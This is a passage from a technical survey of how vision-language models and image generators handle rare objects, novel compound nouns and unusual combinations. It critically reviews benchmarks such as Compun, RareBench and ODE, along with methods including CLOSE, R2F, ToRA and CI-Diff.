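Novelty is still useful evidence. Between 33% and 48% of the rare objects it flagged were absent, compared with 13% of all AMBER mentions for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 16% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The comparison would be fairer with the rate for rare objects alone, which the paper doesn't give. CLOSE combines novelty with three signals that depend less on earlier examples:

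- Image dependence is how much the internal state changes when a plain grey picture replaces the image. A small change suggests that the word doesn't come from the image.
- Visual drift is how far the internal state has moved away from the image's features since the caption began.
- Hesitation is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words.

The verifier turns each signal into a rank between 0 and 1 and averages the four ranks. A real ptarmigan might rank 0.95 on novelty but only 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35 on the others. Its average is then 0.5, well below the cutoff for the most suspicious eighth of mentions. With all four signals, the share of rare mentions in that eighth fell from 29–50% to 13–23% on AMBER, still well above their 5–8% share of all mentions. On COCO, it fell from 6–16% to 1–10%.

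Those figures describe the examples used to train part of the verifier, which learns to treat the most suspicious eighth as hallucinations. This part counts for 30% of the final decision, and the other 70% comes from asking the model separately whether the object is in the image. The paper doesn't report how many of the finally rejected objects were rare, so it's unclear whether the separate question corrects the bias or leaves some of it.

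This matters because CLOSE rejects a fixed share of mentions. In one test on AMBER, it was set to reject 35% of Qwen3-VL-8B's mentions. Only about 16% were hallucinations, so even a perfect ranking would have removed many real objects. Hallucinations fell from 1,034 to 85, but the captions also lost 1,297 of 5,258 real objects. If real rare objects rank as more suspicious than real common ones, CLOSE will remove the rare ones first.

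The separate question may have the reverse problem, because DASH used the same kind of question and found many false "yes" answers about rare objects. The verifier could then keep some rare objects that are absent while rejecting others that are present. Counting each error separately for rare and common categories would show how often it happens.

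## Compound nouns: Compun and tests of new noun pairs

Many things in WorldVQA are hard to name because their names are rare. A name can also be difficult when its words are familiar but seldom appear together. A compound noun, such as "lab coat", joins two or more words to name one thing. Most individual compounds are rare, but people can usually work out what a new one means from its parts.

### What a compound leaves unstated

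A compound noun doesn't show how its nouns are related. A beach house is a house on a beach, but a chocolate bunny is chocolate in the shape of a bunny. More than one relation can hold at once, and *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) gives the example of a "business zone", which both contains businesses and exists for business. People tend to agree on how to read even a new compound. They would take a "cactus fish" to be spiky rather than green, because spikes are more characteristic of cacti.

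Compounds also differ in how much of each noun is visible. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Compound Nouns?* (Kumar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types. A picture of a snow ball shows both snow and a ball. A coffee grain looks like an ordinary grain, and "coffee" only modifies its appearance. A cricket bat looks like neither the insect nor the flying mammal. A model could identify the snow ball by looking for the two named things, but it would need to have learned the whole name to identify the cricket bat.

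### New compounds in text

Coil and Shwartz tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model, could explain compounds that hardly ever appear on the web. They gave it ten examples of explained compounds and then asked it what others meant. For common compounds, they used a cleaned version of an older test, with 110 compounds such as "access road". For rare ones, they took the 500 noun pairs from an existing collection that appeared least often in C4, a very large body of web text. They kept the 83 they could make sense of and added 22 from tweets.

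Crowd workers acting as judges accepted 95.6% of GPT-3's explanations of common compounds and 83.8% of those of rare or novel ones. They rejected explanations in the second set almost four times as often, though the two sets also contain different nouns and relations. Other crowd workers wrote their own explanations of the rare compounds, and the judges accepted only 73.3% of these. Coil and Shwartz suspect that the writers hurried because they were paid a fixed amount per explanation, and found that the judges had rejected some reasonable answers, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-3 explained rare compounds better than people.

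One of GPT-3's explanations of "chocolate crocodile" described a large, aggressive reptile native to Africa and did not mention chocolate. A vision-language model that interpreted the name this way would look for a live crocodile.

To test whether GPT-3 was copying, the researchers measured what share of the three- to five-word sequences in its explanations also appeared in the web corpus C4. The share ranged from 34% to 94%, depending on the length of the sequence and the kind of compound. They conclude that GPT-3 succeeded largely by copying definitions or parts of them, and that copying helped less with novel compounds. Among the sequences found in C4, 97% of those for common compounds and 80% of those for novel compounds came from correct explanations. But these figures are close to the shares of all explanations that were correct, 96% and 84%, so overlap with the web made little difference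 to whether an explanation was right. Short sequences like "a type of" are also very common, so overlap doesn't necessarily mean copying.

Other text studies disagree about how well models generalise. *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (2022) found that GPT-3 interpreted new compounds such as "stew skillet" much as people did. In *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* (2024), Rambelli, Collacciani and colleagues report "serious limitations" when models had to apply the relation in an established compound to a similar new one, such as "carrot dessert". Their models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. They also show that analogy can support more than one reading, since a "mud man" could deliver mud, like a milkman, or collect it, like a garbage man. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*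 (2025), a program that used only analogy did worse than the best language model on new phrases like "counterfeit scarf", which suggests that the language model did not rely on analogy alone.

### Adding pictures to the words

*Visually Grounded Interpretation of Noun-Noun Compounds in English* (Lang, van der Plas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pictures help a program identify the relation between two nouns. The researchers represented each noun by a list of numbers learned from text and, where possible, by the average features of ten ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier chose among 12 broad kinds of relation. Every test compound was new to the classifier, but the researchers varied whether its parts had appeared in other compounds during training. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the kinds of relation and weighted by their frequency.

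| Parts of the test compounds | Compounds in training | Words only | Words and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may be familiar | 13,835 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| First noun unseen | 9,555 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| Last noun unseen | 9,048 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Both unseen | 4,650 | 49.1 | 50.8 |

Pictures added less than two points in every row, and the gain was statistically significant only in the first and last rows. But Lang and colleagues had enough photographs for under 40% of the nouns and entered zeros for the rest, so pictures might have helped more with better coverage.

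Unfamiliar nouns had a much larger effect. With words only, F1 was 25 points lower when the classifier had seen neither noun than when it could have seen both. Some of this loss probably comes from the smaller training set, which had a third as many compounds. The two middle rows have similar amounts of training data, and in those rows an unseen last noun lowered F1 more than an unseen first noun. So a new compound made of familiar nouns is a different test from one made of unfamiliar nouns, at least for this classifier. The classifier never had to decide whether a picture showed the compound.

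### The Compun benchmark

Kumar and colleagues built a benchmark, Compun, to test models on that decision. It has 400 compounds, each with three pictures. For "lab coat", one picture would show a lab coat, one a lab and one a coat. The researchers took the compounds from earlier studies, GPT-4 and the internet, and kept the most widely used. They dropped compounds like "cheesecake", which is hard to tell apart from other cakes in a picture. Four annotators then collected the pictures through image search.

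The models are all of the CLIP type and receive the text "A photo of a lab coat". A compound counts as correct only if both of these hold:

- similarity(text, compound picture) > similarity(text, first-noun picture)
- similarity(text, compound picture) > similarity(text, second-noun picture)

If the lab coat scores 0.26, the plain coat 0.25 and the lab 0.20, the model is right. If the plain coat scores 0.27 instead, the model is wrong, even though it still scores the lab coat above the lab.

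| Model or method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 96.25 |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 83.90 |
| MetaCLIP | 81.35 |
| ALBEF | 80.55 |
| BLIP | 79.85 |
| CLIP | 78.25 |
| CLIP, nouns reversed | 41.00 |
| CLIP, with example captions | 86.50 |
| OpenCLIP, with example captions | 86.25 |
| Chance | 33.33 |

Reversing the nouns lowered CLIP's accuracy by 37 points. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP has some understanding of how the nouns are related. A model that treated the name as an unordered pair of words would have scored the same both ways, so CLIP uses word order. But it may simply have learned "lab coat" as a whole, which would also explain why it does worse with "coat lab".

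A lower score is also sometimes the right response to a reversed name. A "house dog" is a dog, so a model that understood the phrase should choose the dog over the dog house. "Boat house" becomes "house boat", a different object that appears elsewhere in Compun. Many other names are single words, such as "butterfly", and become nonsense when reversed.

GPT-4 writes the example captions, five short descriptions of scenes containing the compound. CLIP compares each picture with five prompts, one per caption, and the method selects the picture with the highest average similarity. For "cricket bat", the captions add words like "player" and "wooden", so CLIP no longer relies on the name alone for the meaning. One caption raised accuracy only to 79.55%, and more than five brought almost no further gain. OpenCLIP improved by only 2.35 points with five captions. The method relies on a text model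 to interpret the compound, and for a new compound that model would have the same problem that GPT-3 had with the chocolate crocodile.

### Where CLIP goes wrong

CLIP made the most errors on compounds where only one of the nouns is clearly visible, like "coffee grain", and the fewest on those where neither is, like "cricket bat". Kumar and colleagues infer that CLIP has a limited understanding of compounds in which one noun acts as an attribute of the other. But they compare numbers of errors, and some types contain more compounds than others. CLIP's accuracy of 78.25% corresponds to 87 errors. If CLIP were equally likely to fail on every compound, those errors would be distributed roughly as follows.

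| Nouns visible in the picture | Compounds | Errors expected at an equal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One, as in "coffee grain" | 199 | 43 |
| Both, as in "snow ball" | 106 | 23 |
| Neither, as in "cricket bat" | 95 | 21 |

This is the same order that the researchers found, so we would need separate error rates to show that the first type is harder. Even a higher error rate wouldn't show why, because the model has to distinguish a coffee grain from a picture of another grain, while the alternatives to a cricket bat look nothing like it. Compun, like UOUO, may partly measure how well a model distinguishes objects that look alike.

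When CLIP had to choose from all the pictures in the benchmark for each name, its accuracy fell to 12%. The accuracy expected from random guessing also fell, from one in three to one in 1,200, so CLIP still did about 144 times better than chance. More importantly, some names now had several right answers. The list contains both "snow ball" and "snowball", "streetlight" and "street lamp", and "trash can" and "wastebasket". A picture of "coat" might also show a lab coat. The 12% therefore understates how often CLIP found a suitable picture.

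Compun also doesn't show how models handle rare names. Its list includes a few, such as "chocolate crocodile", "pizza lady" and "horse earrings", but Kumar and colleagues don't score them separately. They leave newly coined compounds to future work and expect them to be especially hard, because the names or the things may never have appeared in the training data. They also leave out models that generate answers, so Compun doesn't test for invented objects. Compun is evidence that models have trouble combining even common nouns, so a failure on a new compound wouldn't by itself show that novelty was the cause.

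### Compounds and models that write answers

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test that combines pictures with novel or nonsense compounds and asks models to write answers about them. The closest recent work uses established idioms. Wei He (2026), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, gave eight models, five of which write answers, pictures of the literal and idiomatic meanings of 100 compounds. For "night owl", one picture shows an owl and the other a person who stays up late. The difference between the model's scores for the two pictures is its literal bias:

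literal bias = fit of the literal picture − fit of the idiomatic picture

All eight models leaned towards the literal picture. With detailed pictures, the median bias was 0.058 for GPT-5 and 0.064 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, based on each model's rating of its own confidence from 0 to 1. It was 0.131 for InternVL3-78B, but that score came from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Simplified drawings reduced the bias of every model, to 0.014 for GPT-5 and 0.072 for InternVL3. Preferring the literal picture isn't necessarily a mistake, since the models saw only the bare name and a picture of an owl at night also fits "night owl".

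A second test, which did have right answers, gave the models a short description of the intended meaning and had them choose among five pictures. With detailed pictures, GPT-5 and Claude averaged 78.5%, the open answer-writing models 61.8% and the CLIP-type models 42.3%. With simplified drawings, the same groups averaged 91.3%, 74.2% and 58.7%. Because the description supplied the meaning, the test measures how well a model matches a meaning to a picture more than how well it understands the compound. Wei He acknowledges that the drawings may also have been easier for reasons other than their lack of detail, such as their flat style.

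Other studies each cover one part of the missing test. *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks models to identify and explain pictures that blend two things, such as a fish and garbage, so the novelty is in the picture rather than a name. *HypoTermQA* (2024) tests whether text models make up facts about invented terms, such as a "Wolf" language model that didn't exist.

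### Separating new combinations from rare parts

A test of novel compounds would have to vary two things independently, the familiarity of the compound and that of its parts. This gives four groups, with one example in each:

| | Both parts common | One part rare |
|---|---|---|
| Common compound | chocolate bunny | wheelbarrow |
| Novel compound | chocolate crocodile | chocolate ptarmigan |

Common compounds with a rare part are the hardest group to fill. Every use of a compound also uses its parts, so a part can't be rarer overall than the compound. It can only be rare on its own, as "barrow" is outside "wheelbarrow". Compun mainly covers common compounds with common parts. Lang and colleagues' splits resemble the two groups of novel compounds, but they were used with a classifier that only had to name a relation between the nouns.

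Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% on common compounds with common parts, 85% on those with a rare part, 80% on novel compounds with common parts and 75% on novel ones with a rare part. Novelty then costs 10 points in either column and a rare part costs 5 points in either row. If the last figure were 55% instead, novelty would cost 30 points when a part is rare:

extra cost = (85 − 55) − (90 − 80) = 20 points

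In that case, a test that used only objects like chocolate ptarmigans would greatly exaggerate the effect of novelty alone. The chocolate crocodile would help to separate two of the earlier explanations for hallucination. Models should have little trouble with it if hallucination comes from a prior over single names, but more if it comes from learning names together with the things that usually appear with them. The researchers would also need to test each noun alone, because a model that fails on a chocolate ptarmigan may simply be unable to recognise ptarmigans.

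*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) produced novel compounds by recombining the parts of known ones, removing any existing words and keeping a random 10,000. This method could easily supply new names, with common parts for the first novel group and rare parts for the second. But it is unclear what some of the results, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise", would look like, so people would have to agree on their meanings before a model's answer could be judged wrong. The names would also need replacing from time to time as they spread. For example, "chocolate crocodile" now appears in several papers and perhaps in training data.

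Suitable pictures are also hard to find. In *A Couch Potato is not a Potato on a Couch*, Kurtyigit, Frassinelli and colleagues (2025) found that a Bing search for "couch potato" returned potatoes on couches. They also had an image generator draw 88 compounds and their separate nouns, then correlated the similarity between each compound's picture and its nouns' pictures with how literally people thought each noun contributed to the meaning. When they gave the generator only the name, the correlations were close to zero (−0.005 for the first noun and 0.043 for the second). With descriptions of whole scenes, they rose to 0.457 and 0.440. Test builders would therefore need to describe the scene, and use the same method in all four groups so that drawing faults aren't mistaken for an effect of novelty.

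To measure hallucination, a test should leave the compound out of half its pictures but keep the compound's parts. For example, a picture could show a live crocodile beside a bar of chocolate, with the question "Is there a chocolate crocodile in the image?" A "yes" would mean that the model had joined two separate things into one that isn't there. This goes further than the ODE protocol, covered below, which tests objects that only share an image. DASH found something similar with an existing name, when a model reported a bluehead in rooms with blue furniture.

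## Unusual word combinations as prompts for image generators: RareBench

A name like "chocolate crocodile" can also be a prompt for an image generator, where the equivalent of hallucination is a picture that doesn't match the prompt. A generator asked for a hairy frog may draw one with the usual smooth skin. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other common failures. The attribute can turn into a separate object, as when a request for a butterfly-shaped bowl produces an ordinary bowl and a butterfly. It can also override the object's other features, so that a thorny dolphin becomes a spiky creature that no longer looks like a dolphin.

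### When the usual form wins

Ni and colleagues divide a prompt into an object and its attributes, such as a monkfish that is horned and bearded. They call a combination c rare if its probability in the training data is close to zero:

p(c) ≈ 0

The model may still have learned each part well. In their account, the strong prior of the base object suppresses the rare attribute, an effect they call "prior dominance". The model draws an ordinary monkfish even though it can draw horns and beards on other things. *DCR* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why generators tend to draw more common scenes when prompted for a snowy beach or a rainbow at night.

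The definition is broader than the explanation, because the probability is a product:

p(horned, bearded, monkfish) = p(monkfish) × p(horned, bearded | monkfish)

Prior dominance concerns only the second factor. The product can also be tiny because the object itself is rare. For example, monkfish are much less common in photographs than dogs. A long list of ordinary things also has a very low probability. For pairs, the PMI measure that Qu and Xie used avoids this problem.

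### The 320 prompts

*Rare-to-Frequent* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced RareBench, which has 40 prompts in each of eight categories, five involving one object and three involving several. The earlier DrawBench (2022) includes prompts with rare words, which test whether a generator knows those words. RareBench's prompts instead combine mostly familiar words in strange ways.

A GPT model helped write RareBench's prompts, and GPT-4 then judged that 98.1% of them contained a rare concept, compared with 62.0% for DVMP and 17.4% for T2I-CompBench, two older benchmarks. GPT-4's judgments are hardly an independent check, and they don't show how often the combinations occur in training data.

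Park and colleagues did use caption counts in a separate experiment. They prompted Stable Diffusion 3.0 (SD 3.0) for flower-patterned versions of various animals, and the pictures matched the prompts less well when the animal's name was rarer in LAION-400M. But the counts measure how rare the animal's name is, not how rare the combination is. SD 3.0 may draw rare animals badly even without the pattern, which the researchers could have tested by requesting the same animals without it.

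### Rare-to-Frequent

SD 3.0 is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, following the prompt at each one. The early steps mostly settle the rough shapes and the later ones the details. Park and colleagues' method, Rare-to-Frequent (R2F), changes the prompt during these steps and leaves the model itself alone. For a picture of a hairy scorpion fighting a snake among glass cactuses, it works as follows:

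1. GPT-4o splits the prompt by object and picks out the rare parts, which are the hairy scorpion and the glass cactuses.
2. It replaces each noun with one that suits the attribute better, giving "hairy insect" and "plants made of glass".
3. It rates how much visual detail each part needs, from 1 to 5. The scorpion gets a 5 and the cactuses a 3.
4. The generator alternates between the familiar wording and the original. Out of 50 steps, this lasts for about the first 40 for the scorpion and the first 20 for the cactuses. The remaining steps use only the original wording.

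The table gives scores out of 100 for how well the pictures match the prompts, according to GPT-4o and to human raters.

| Category and example | SD 3.0, GPT-4o | R2F, GPT-4o | SD 3.0, people | R2F, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property: a hairy frog | 49.4 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.3 |
| Shape: a banana-shaped apple | 76.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Texture: a tiger-striped lizard | 53.1 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
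| Action: a yawning crab | 71.9 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Complex, one object: a rainbow elephant spitting fire | 65.0 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| Several objects: a hairy shark and two wigged octopuses | 55.0 | 70.0 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Relation: a thorny snake coiled around a star-shaped drum | 51.2 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Complex, several objects: a lion in a detective hat on a pirate ship | 70.0 | 73.8 | 63.5 | 67.3 |

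R2F helped most with properties and textures. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since each score is an average over only 40 prompts. If individual pictures' scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a category average would have a standard error of about 5 points (30 ÷ √40).

Some of the original failures came from the wording of the prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased them to make them easier to draw, SD 3.0's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 on properties and from 71.9 to 85.6 on actions, above R2F's 80.0 on actions. But its score on shapes fell from 76.3 to 65.6.

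Park and colleagues explain R2F with a simplified model that differs from prior dominance. In this model, a picture has one coordinate for its attribute and one for its object. Given "furry frog", the generator aims at the right place but is very unsure about the fur, with a standard deviation of 20 where the correct value is 1. Given "furry dog", it is sure about the fur, but the object is 10 units away from a frog. Combining the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives:

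spread of the attribute = 1 ÷ √(0.8/20² + 0.2/1²) ≈ 2.2

error in the object = 0.2 × 10 = 2

The mixture has much less uncertainty about the fur, but it also makes the frog slightly like a dog. But in the simplified model, the generator is uncertain about the frog's skin rather than biased towards smooth skin. Such a generator should produce frogs with all kinds of skin, whereas prior dominance predicts mostly smooth ones. R2F could work in either case, because a familiar prompt can reduce uncertainty or counteract a bias.

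R2F improved scores less on DVMP and T2I-CompBench, and Park and colleagues conclude that its benefit grows with the rarity of the prompts. This follows partly from R2F's design, which changes nothing when GPT-4o finds no rare concept. *ADAPT* (2026) also criticises the reliance on GPT-4o, because its answers vary between runs and make the images vary too. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) replaces R2F's alternation between frequent and rare prompts with a gradual shift from frequent to rare, but leaves compositional concepts to future work.

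### Knowledge the generator already had

A generator can draw a child riding a swing but fail to draw a carrot riding one. In *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2025) infer from this example that the model has learned what riding a swing looks like but doesn't apply it to the carrot. Their method, ToRA, is meant to make the model apply what it has learned, without a language model or retraining.

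ToRA changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which generators like SD 3.0 process together with the unfinished picture in a series of blocks. Before each block, ToRA stretches the embeddings by a factor of 1.3 along the main directions in which they vary. This moves the embeddings of words such as "carrot" and "swing" further apart, so one word is less likely to dominate the other. In about a quarter of 500 trials, stretching alone failed to bring the embeddings closer to the prompt's overall meaning. ToRA therefore also rotates the less important directions towards the difference between the prompt's embedding and that of an empty prompt.

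With ToRA, SD 3.0's average GPT-4o score over the eight categories rose from 61.5 to 78.4, compared with 75.7 for R2F. The model's weights did not change and no outside source supplied hints about the prompt, so most of the knowledge needed must already have been in the weights. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* supports this, reporting that existing generators can draw rare things correctly from well-chosen starting noise, though choosing the noise requires a few reference pictures. Min and colleagues found something similar in models that name things.

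SD 3.0 also had trouble keeping the parts of ordinary prompts apart, so the problem that ToRA fixes may not be specific to rare combinations. On GenEval, a benchmark of common objects, ToRA raised SD 3.0's score for giving attributes to the right objects from 0.36 to 0.61, and for placing objects correctly from 0.34 to 0.50. RareBench has no matched common prompts, such as "a hairy dog" for "a hairy frog", to show how much rarity adds to the problem.

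### Removing the usual form

CI-Diff, from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, tries to counteract the prior directly. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove. CI-Diff obtains one prediction for the full prompt and another for the object alone, then adds a multiple of the difference:

new prediction = usual prediction + s × (prediction for "hairy octopus" − prediction for "octopus")

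The difference should be mainly the hairiness, which CI-Diff amplifies with s = 5. Too much hairiness can destroy the shape of the octopus, so the method also supplies the outline of an ordinary octopus during the middle 80% of the steps.

Jiang and colleagues used another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as the judge. On the newer generator SD 3.5, CI-Diff raised the average score over RareBench's categories from 79.1 to 88.4. Actions gained 14.5 points, but relations between objects gained only 2.5. The method also worked when the researchers replaced "octopus" in the formula with an unrelated prompt such as "a car", or with no text at all. With no text, the formula only makes the generator follow the whole prompt more strongly, so part of the improvement probably doesn't come from removing the usual octopus. Using the object's own name worked best overall, which is consistent with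 the prior explanation.

RADIANCE compares the unfinished picture with a reference picture of the object and one of the attribute, and strengthens whichever is fading. Its average GPT-4o score on SD 3.5 was 84.7, compared with 81.7 for R2F and 75.9 for SD 3.5 alone. SD 3.5 alone did as well as SD 3.0 with R2F, and the benefit of R2F shrank from 14.2 points on SD 3.0 to 5.8 on SD 3.5. These scores can't be used to rank RADIANCE against CI-Diff, because different models judged them.

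### Can the judges see a hairy frog?

A vision-language model that scores these pictures may have the same weaknesses as the generators. It could overlook the hair because frogs are usually smooth, or report hair that isn't there because the prompt mentions it. CLIP has another problem, which Ni and colleagues illustrate with the prompt "a zebra striped rock". A picture where zebra and rock merely appeared together closely resembled both reference pictures, although it didn't show a striped rock.

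Park and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of GPT-4o against the human raters. When scores are averaged over the eight categories, the two rank the ten systems in almost the same order, with only two pairs of adjacent, similarly scored systems swapped. Scores for single categories are less reliable. For properties, GPT-4o scored SynGen, an older method, higher than SD 3.0 (61.3 to 49.4), while people scored SD 3.0 higher (66.9 to 46.9).

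The judges disagree much more about the size of improvements. Three of the studies compare SD 3.0 with and without R2F, and the table shows how many points R2F added according to each judge.

| Judge | Average gain | Gain on property | Gain on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 40.0 | 3.1 |
| Park and colleagues' raters | 6.7 | 19.4 | 1.6 |
| Kang and colleagues' raters | 16.4 | 45.3 | 5.2 |
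| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 8.0 | −8.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues' raters | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

All five found some improvement on average, but the largest estimate is about eleven times the smallest. The human raters differ nearly as much as the models do. For SD 3.0 on properties, Park and colleagues' raters gave 66.9 and Kang and colleagues' gave 33.3, although both papers report the same GPT-4o score. Some of the other differences may come from the rating criteria. Jiang and colleagues told their ten volunteers to consider whether the object kept a natural form, which R2F can distort. The volunteers also rated only five prompts per category.

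I would trust RareBench to separate a strong generator from a weak one, but not to measure how much a method helps. A better check would have people mark whether each requested attribute is visible. Researchers could then calculate, separately for rare and common attributes, how often a judge misses a visible attribute or reports one that is absent.

### From drawing to reading

Generators and models that read images learn from similar collections of captioned pictures, so a bias towards common combinations could affect both. A reading model with this bias would describe a hairy frog as smooth. The results with ToRA also suggest that such errors don't always come from missing knowledge.

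RareBench's failure rates for image generators don't carry over to models that read images, because the two tasks provide different evidence. A generator starts from noise, which contains no information about frogs, so its prior can fill in anything the prompt doesn't firmly establish. A model that reads images has a photograph, in which the frog's hair may be obvious. It may also recognise things that a generator can't draw, and recognising unusual combinations, as in Compun, needs its own test. RareBench also has no questions about absent objects, so it can't measure a false-positive rate.

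Drawing failures matter directly when researchers use generated pictures to test other models, as in the ODE protocol. If the generator is asked for a hairy frog but leaves out the hair, and nobody checks the picture, a model that correctly describes a smooth frog will be marked wrong.

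## Objects that seldom appear together: the ODE protocol

For ODE (Open-Set Dynamic Evaluation), Tu, Hu and Sang (2024) had an image generator draw pairs of objects that often appear together in photographs and pairs that never do. They then asked vision-language models what the pictures showed. Most of the objects are familiar, so ODE mainly tests rare combinations. Researchers can generate new pictures at any time, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen the test.

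### Objects and scores from AMBER

ODE takes its objects from an earlier benchmark, *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which contains 1,004 photographs from COCO's unlabelled test set and from Unsplash, a website of free photographs. Annotators labelled every visible object, including background items such as carpets and floors. This gave 337 kinds of object, more than four times as many as COCO has. For each photograph, they also listed "hallucinatory targets", absent objects that a model might easily hallucinate.

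AMBER scores captions with the per-object version of CHAIR, counting any mentioned object without a label as hallucinated. It adds three other scores, and ODE uses all four:

- Cover = labelled objects that the caption mentions ÷ all labelled objects
- Hal = captions with at least one unlabelled object ÷ all captions
- Cog = mentioned objects on the list of targets ÷ all mentioned objects

AMBER and ODE also include yes-or-no questions, but they calculate precision and recall for "no" answers, whereas POPE calculates them for "yes" answers. Recall is thus the share of absent objects that get a "no", and the false-positive rate is 100% minus recall. AMBER's 4,924 questions about whether an object is present all concern absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on them. ODE also includes questions about objects that are present.

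### Four levels of co-occurrence

Tu and colleagues represent the objects as a graph. Each object is a point, and a line joins two objects if they appear together in at least one image. The weight of the line, c(i, j), is the number of images that contain both. The researchers choose pairs at four levels:

- Standard: the pairs with the highest c(i, j)
- Long-tail: pairs with ε < c(i, j) < δ, where ε and δ are a lower and an upper limit
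- Random: two objects drawn with equal probability from the whole list, whatever their c(i, j)
- Fictional: pairs with c(i, j) = 0

The name "Long-tail" is misleading because these pairs have moderate counts and the Fictional pairs are rarer. Tu and colleagues give no values for the two limits.

Raw counts also reflect both how strongly two objects are associated and how common each one is. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs show a person, 200 show a car, and 100 show both, which is the number expected by chance. If 20 show a bowl, 20 show a spoon, and 15 show both, the bowl and spoon are strongly associated, but the person and car have the higher count. The PMI measure that Qu and Xie used would rank the bowl and spoon first. ODE's levels may therefore differ in how common the individual objects are as well as in how unusual the pairs are.

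A count of zero may also be weak evidence that a pair is unusual. The counts seem to come from AMBER's own photographs, and 337 objects form 56,616 possible pairs. If each photograph had eight labelled objects, it would contain 28 pairs, and all 1,004 photographs could cover at most 28,112 different pairs. At least half of all possible pairs would then have a count of zero, including many ordinary ones. Most pairs drawn at random would also qualify as Fictional, so similar scores for the two levels would not be surprising.

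### From a pair to a set of questions

One of Tu and colleagues' examples is a dog and a frisbee. The steps from this pair to a scored answer are roughly as follows:

1. The program selects the two objects from the graph and gives them attributes. The dog is black and running, and the frisbee is yellow.
2. It asks the image generator for a picture of a black running dog and a yellow frisbee. It also adds general instructions, such as "photography", and faults to avoid, such as "incomplete body".
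3. The generator draws several versions from different random starting points. An object detector checks each one, and the program discards any picture in which its confidence for an expected object is below 0.65. A picture with 0.93 for the dog and 0.48 for the frisbee would fail.
4. The program asks the model to describe the picture, and then whether it contains a dog, whether the dog is running and so on. It also asks about absent objects, which it chooses by how often they accompany the objects in the picture. For this pair, one might be a person.

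Standard and Long-tail pairs get common attributes, while Random and Fictional pairs get attributes drawn at random, which can produce a yellow deer, for example. A difference in results between Standard and Fictional pairs could therefore come from the strange attributes.

The researchers selected 40 pairs of objects across the four levels and kept 808 pictures, with 8,786 questions and captioning requests. The published percentages are consistent with 202 pictures per level. If the 40 pairs are the total for all levels, each level has about ten pairs with some 20 pictures each, so one difficult pair could noticeably change the average for its level.

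### Results for common and unusual pairs

Tu and colleagues report that hallucinations increase on Random and Fictional pairs, and the supplement to *ODE* describes "sharp performance declines" at these levels. Its full table covers eight models, from MiniGPT-4 to Qwen2-VL, and their averages do not match these descriptions. All figures below are percentages.

| Level | Captions with a hallucination (Hal) | CHAIR per object | Cover | Cog | F1, object existence | False-positive rate |
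|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86 | 46 | 73 | 10 | 63 | 51 |
| Long-tail | 90 | 49 | 69 | 13 | 52 | 60 |
| Random | 79 | 47 | 58 | 5 | 65 | 43 |
| Fictional | 76 | 49 | 56 | 6 | 64 | 44 |

All eight models hallucinated in fewer captions on Fictional pairs than on Standard ones. Every model except CogVLM and mPLUG-Owl also had a higher F1 on Fictional pairs. The models did worst on pairs with moderate counts, and all eight had a lower F1 on Long-tail pairs than on Standard ones, though MiniGPT-4's fell by only 0.4 points.

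As pairs became more unusual, the models in ODE missed more of the objects that were present but did not invent more absent ones. Cover fell from 73% to 56%, so captions left out more of the objects that the pictures were supposed to show. About 3% of "no" answers on Standard pairs were about objects that were present, compared with 11% on Fictional pairs. This fits Qu and Xie's finding that CLIP is worse at naming objects in unusual combinations.

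The table appears to contain a copying error. InternVL-2.5's four caption scores on Standard pairs are identical to Qwen2-VL's on Random pairs (38.5 for CHAIR, 60.9 for Cover, 72.3 for Hal and 4.0 for Cog). The InternVL-2.5 row is probably wrong, since its Cover and Cog scores are well below those of most other models on Standard pairs but normal for Random ones. Leaving both models out of the averages doesn't change the order of the levels. The average share of captions with a hallucination is then 88% for Standard, 90% for Long-tail, 82% for Random and 79% for Fictional.

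### Questions about attributes

The evidence for a decline is stronger for attributes, but another error in the published results obscures it. In the full table, the average F1 on attribute questions is lowest for Standard pairs, at 47%, and reaches 53% for Fictional ones, but the Standard scores cannot be right. LLaVA-1.5's precision is 86.8% for states such as colour, 80.2% for numbers and 74.2% for actions. Its overall precision is a weighted average of the three, so it must lie between 74.2% and 86.8%, but the published figure is 32.6%.

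The same problem affects all five models for which Tu and colleagues publish the separate scores. Each model's overall recall on Standard pairs also equals its recall for states alone. The separate scores are therefore a better guide, although some contain mistakes too. For example, LLaVA-1.5's F1 for numbers on Standard pairs is 94.1%, higher than both its precision and its recall, which is impossible.

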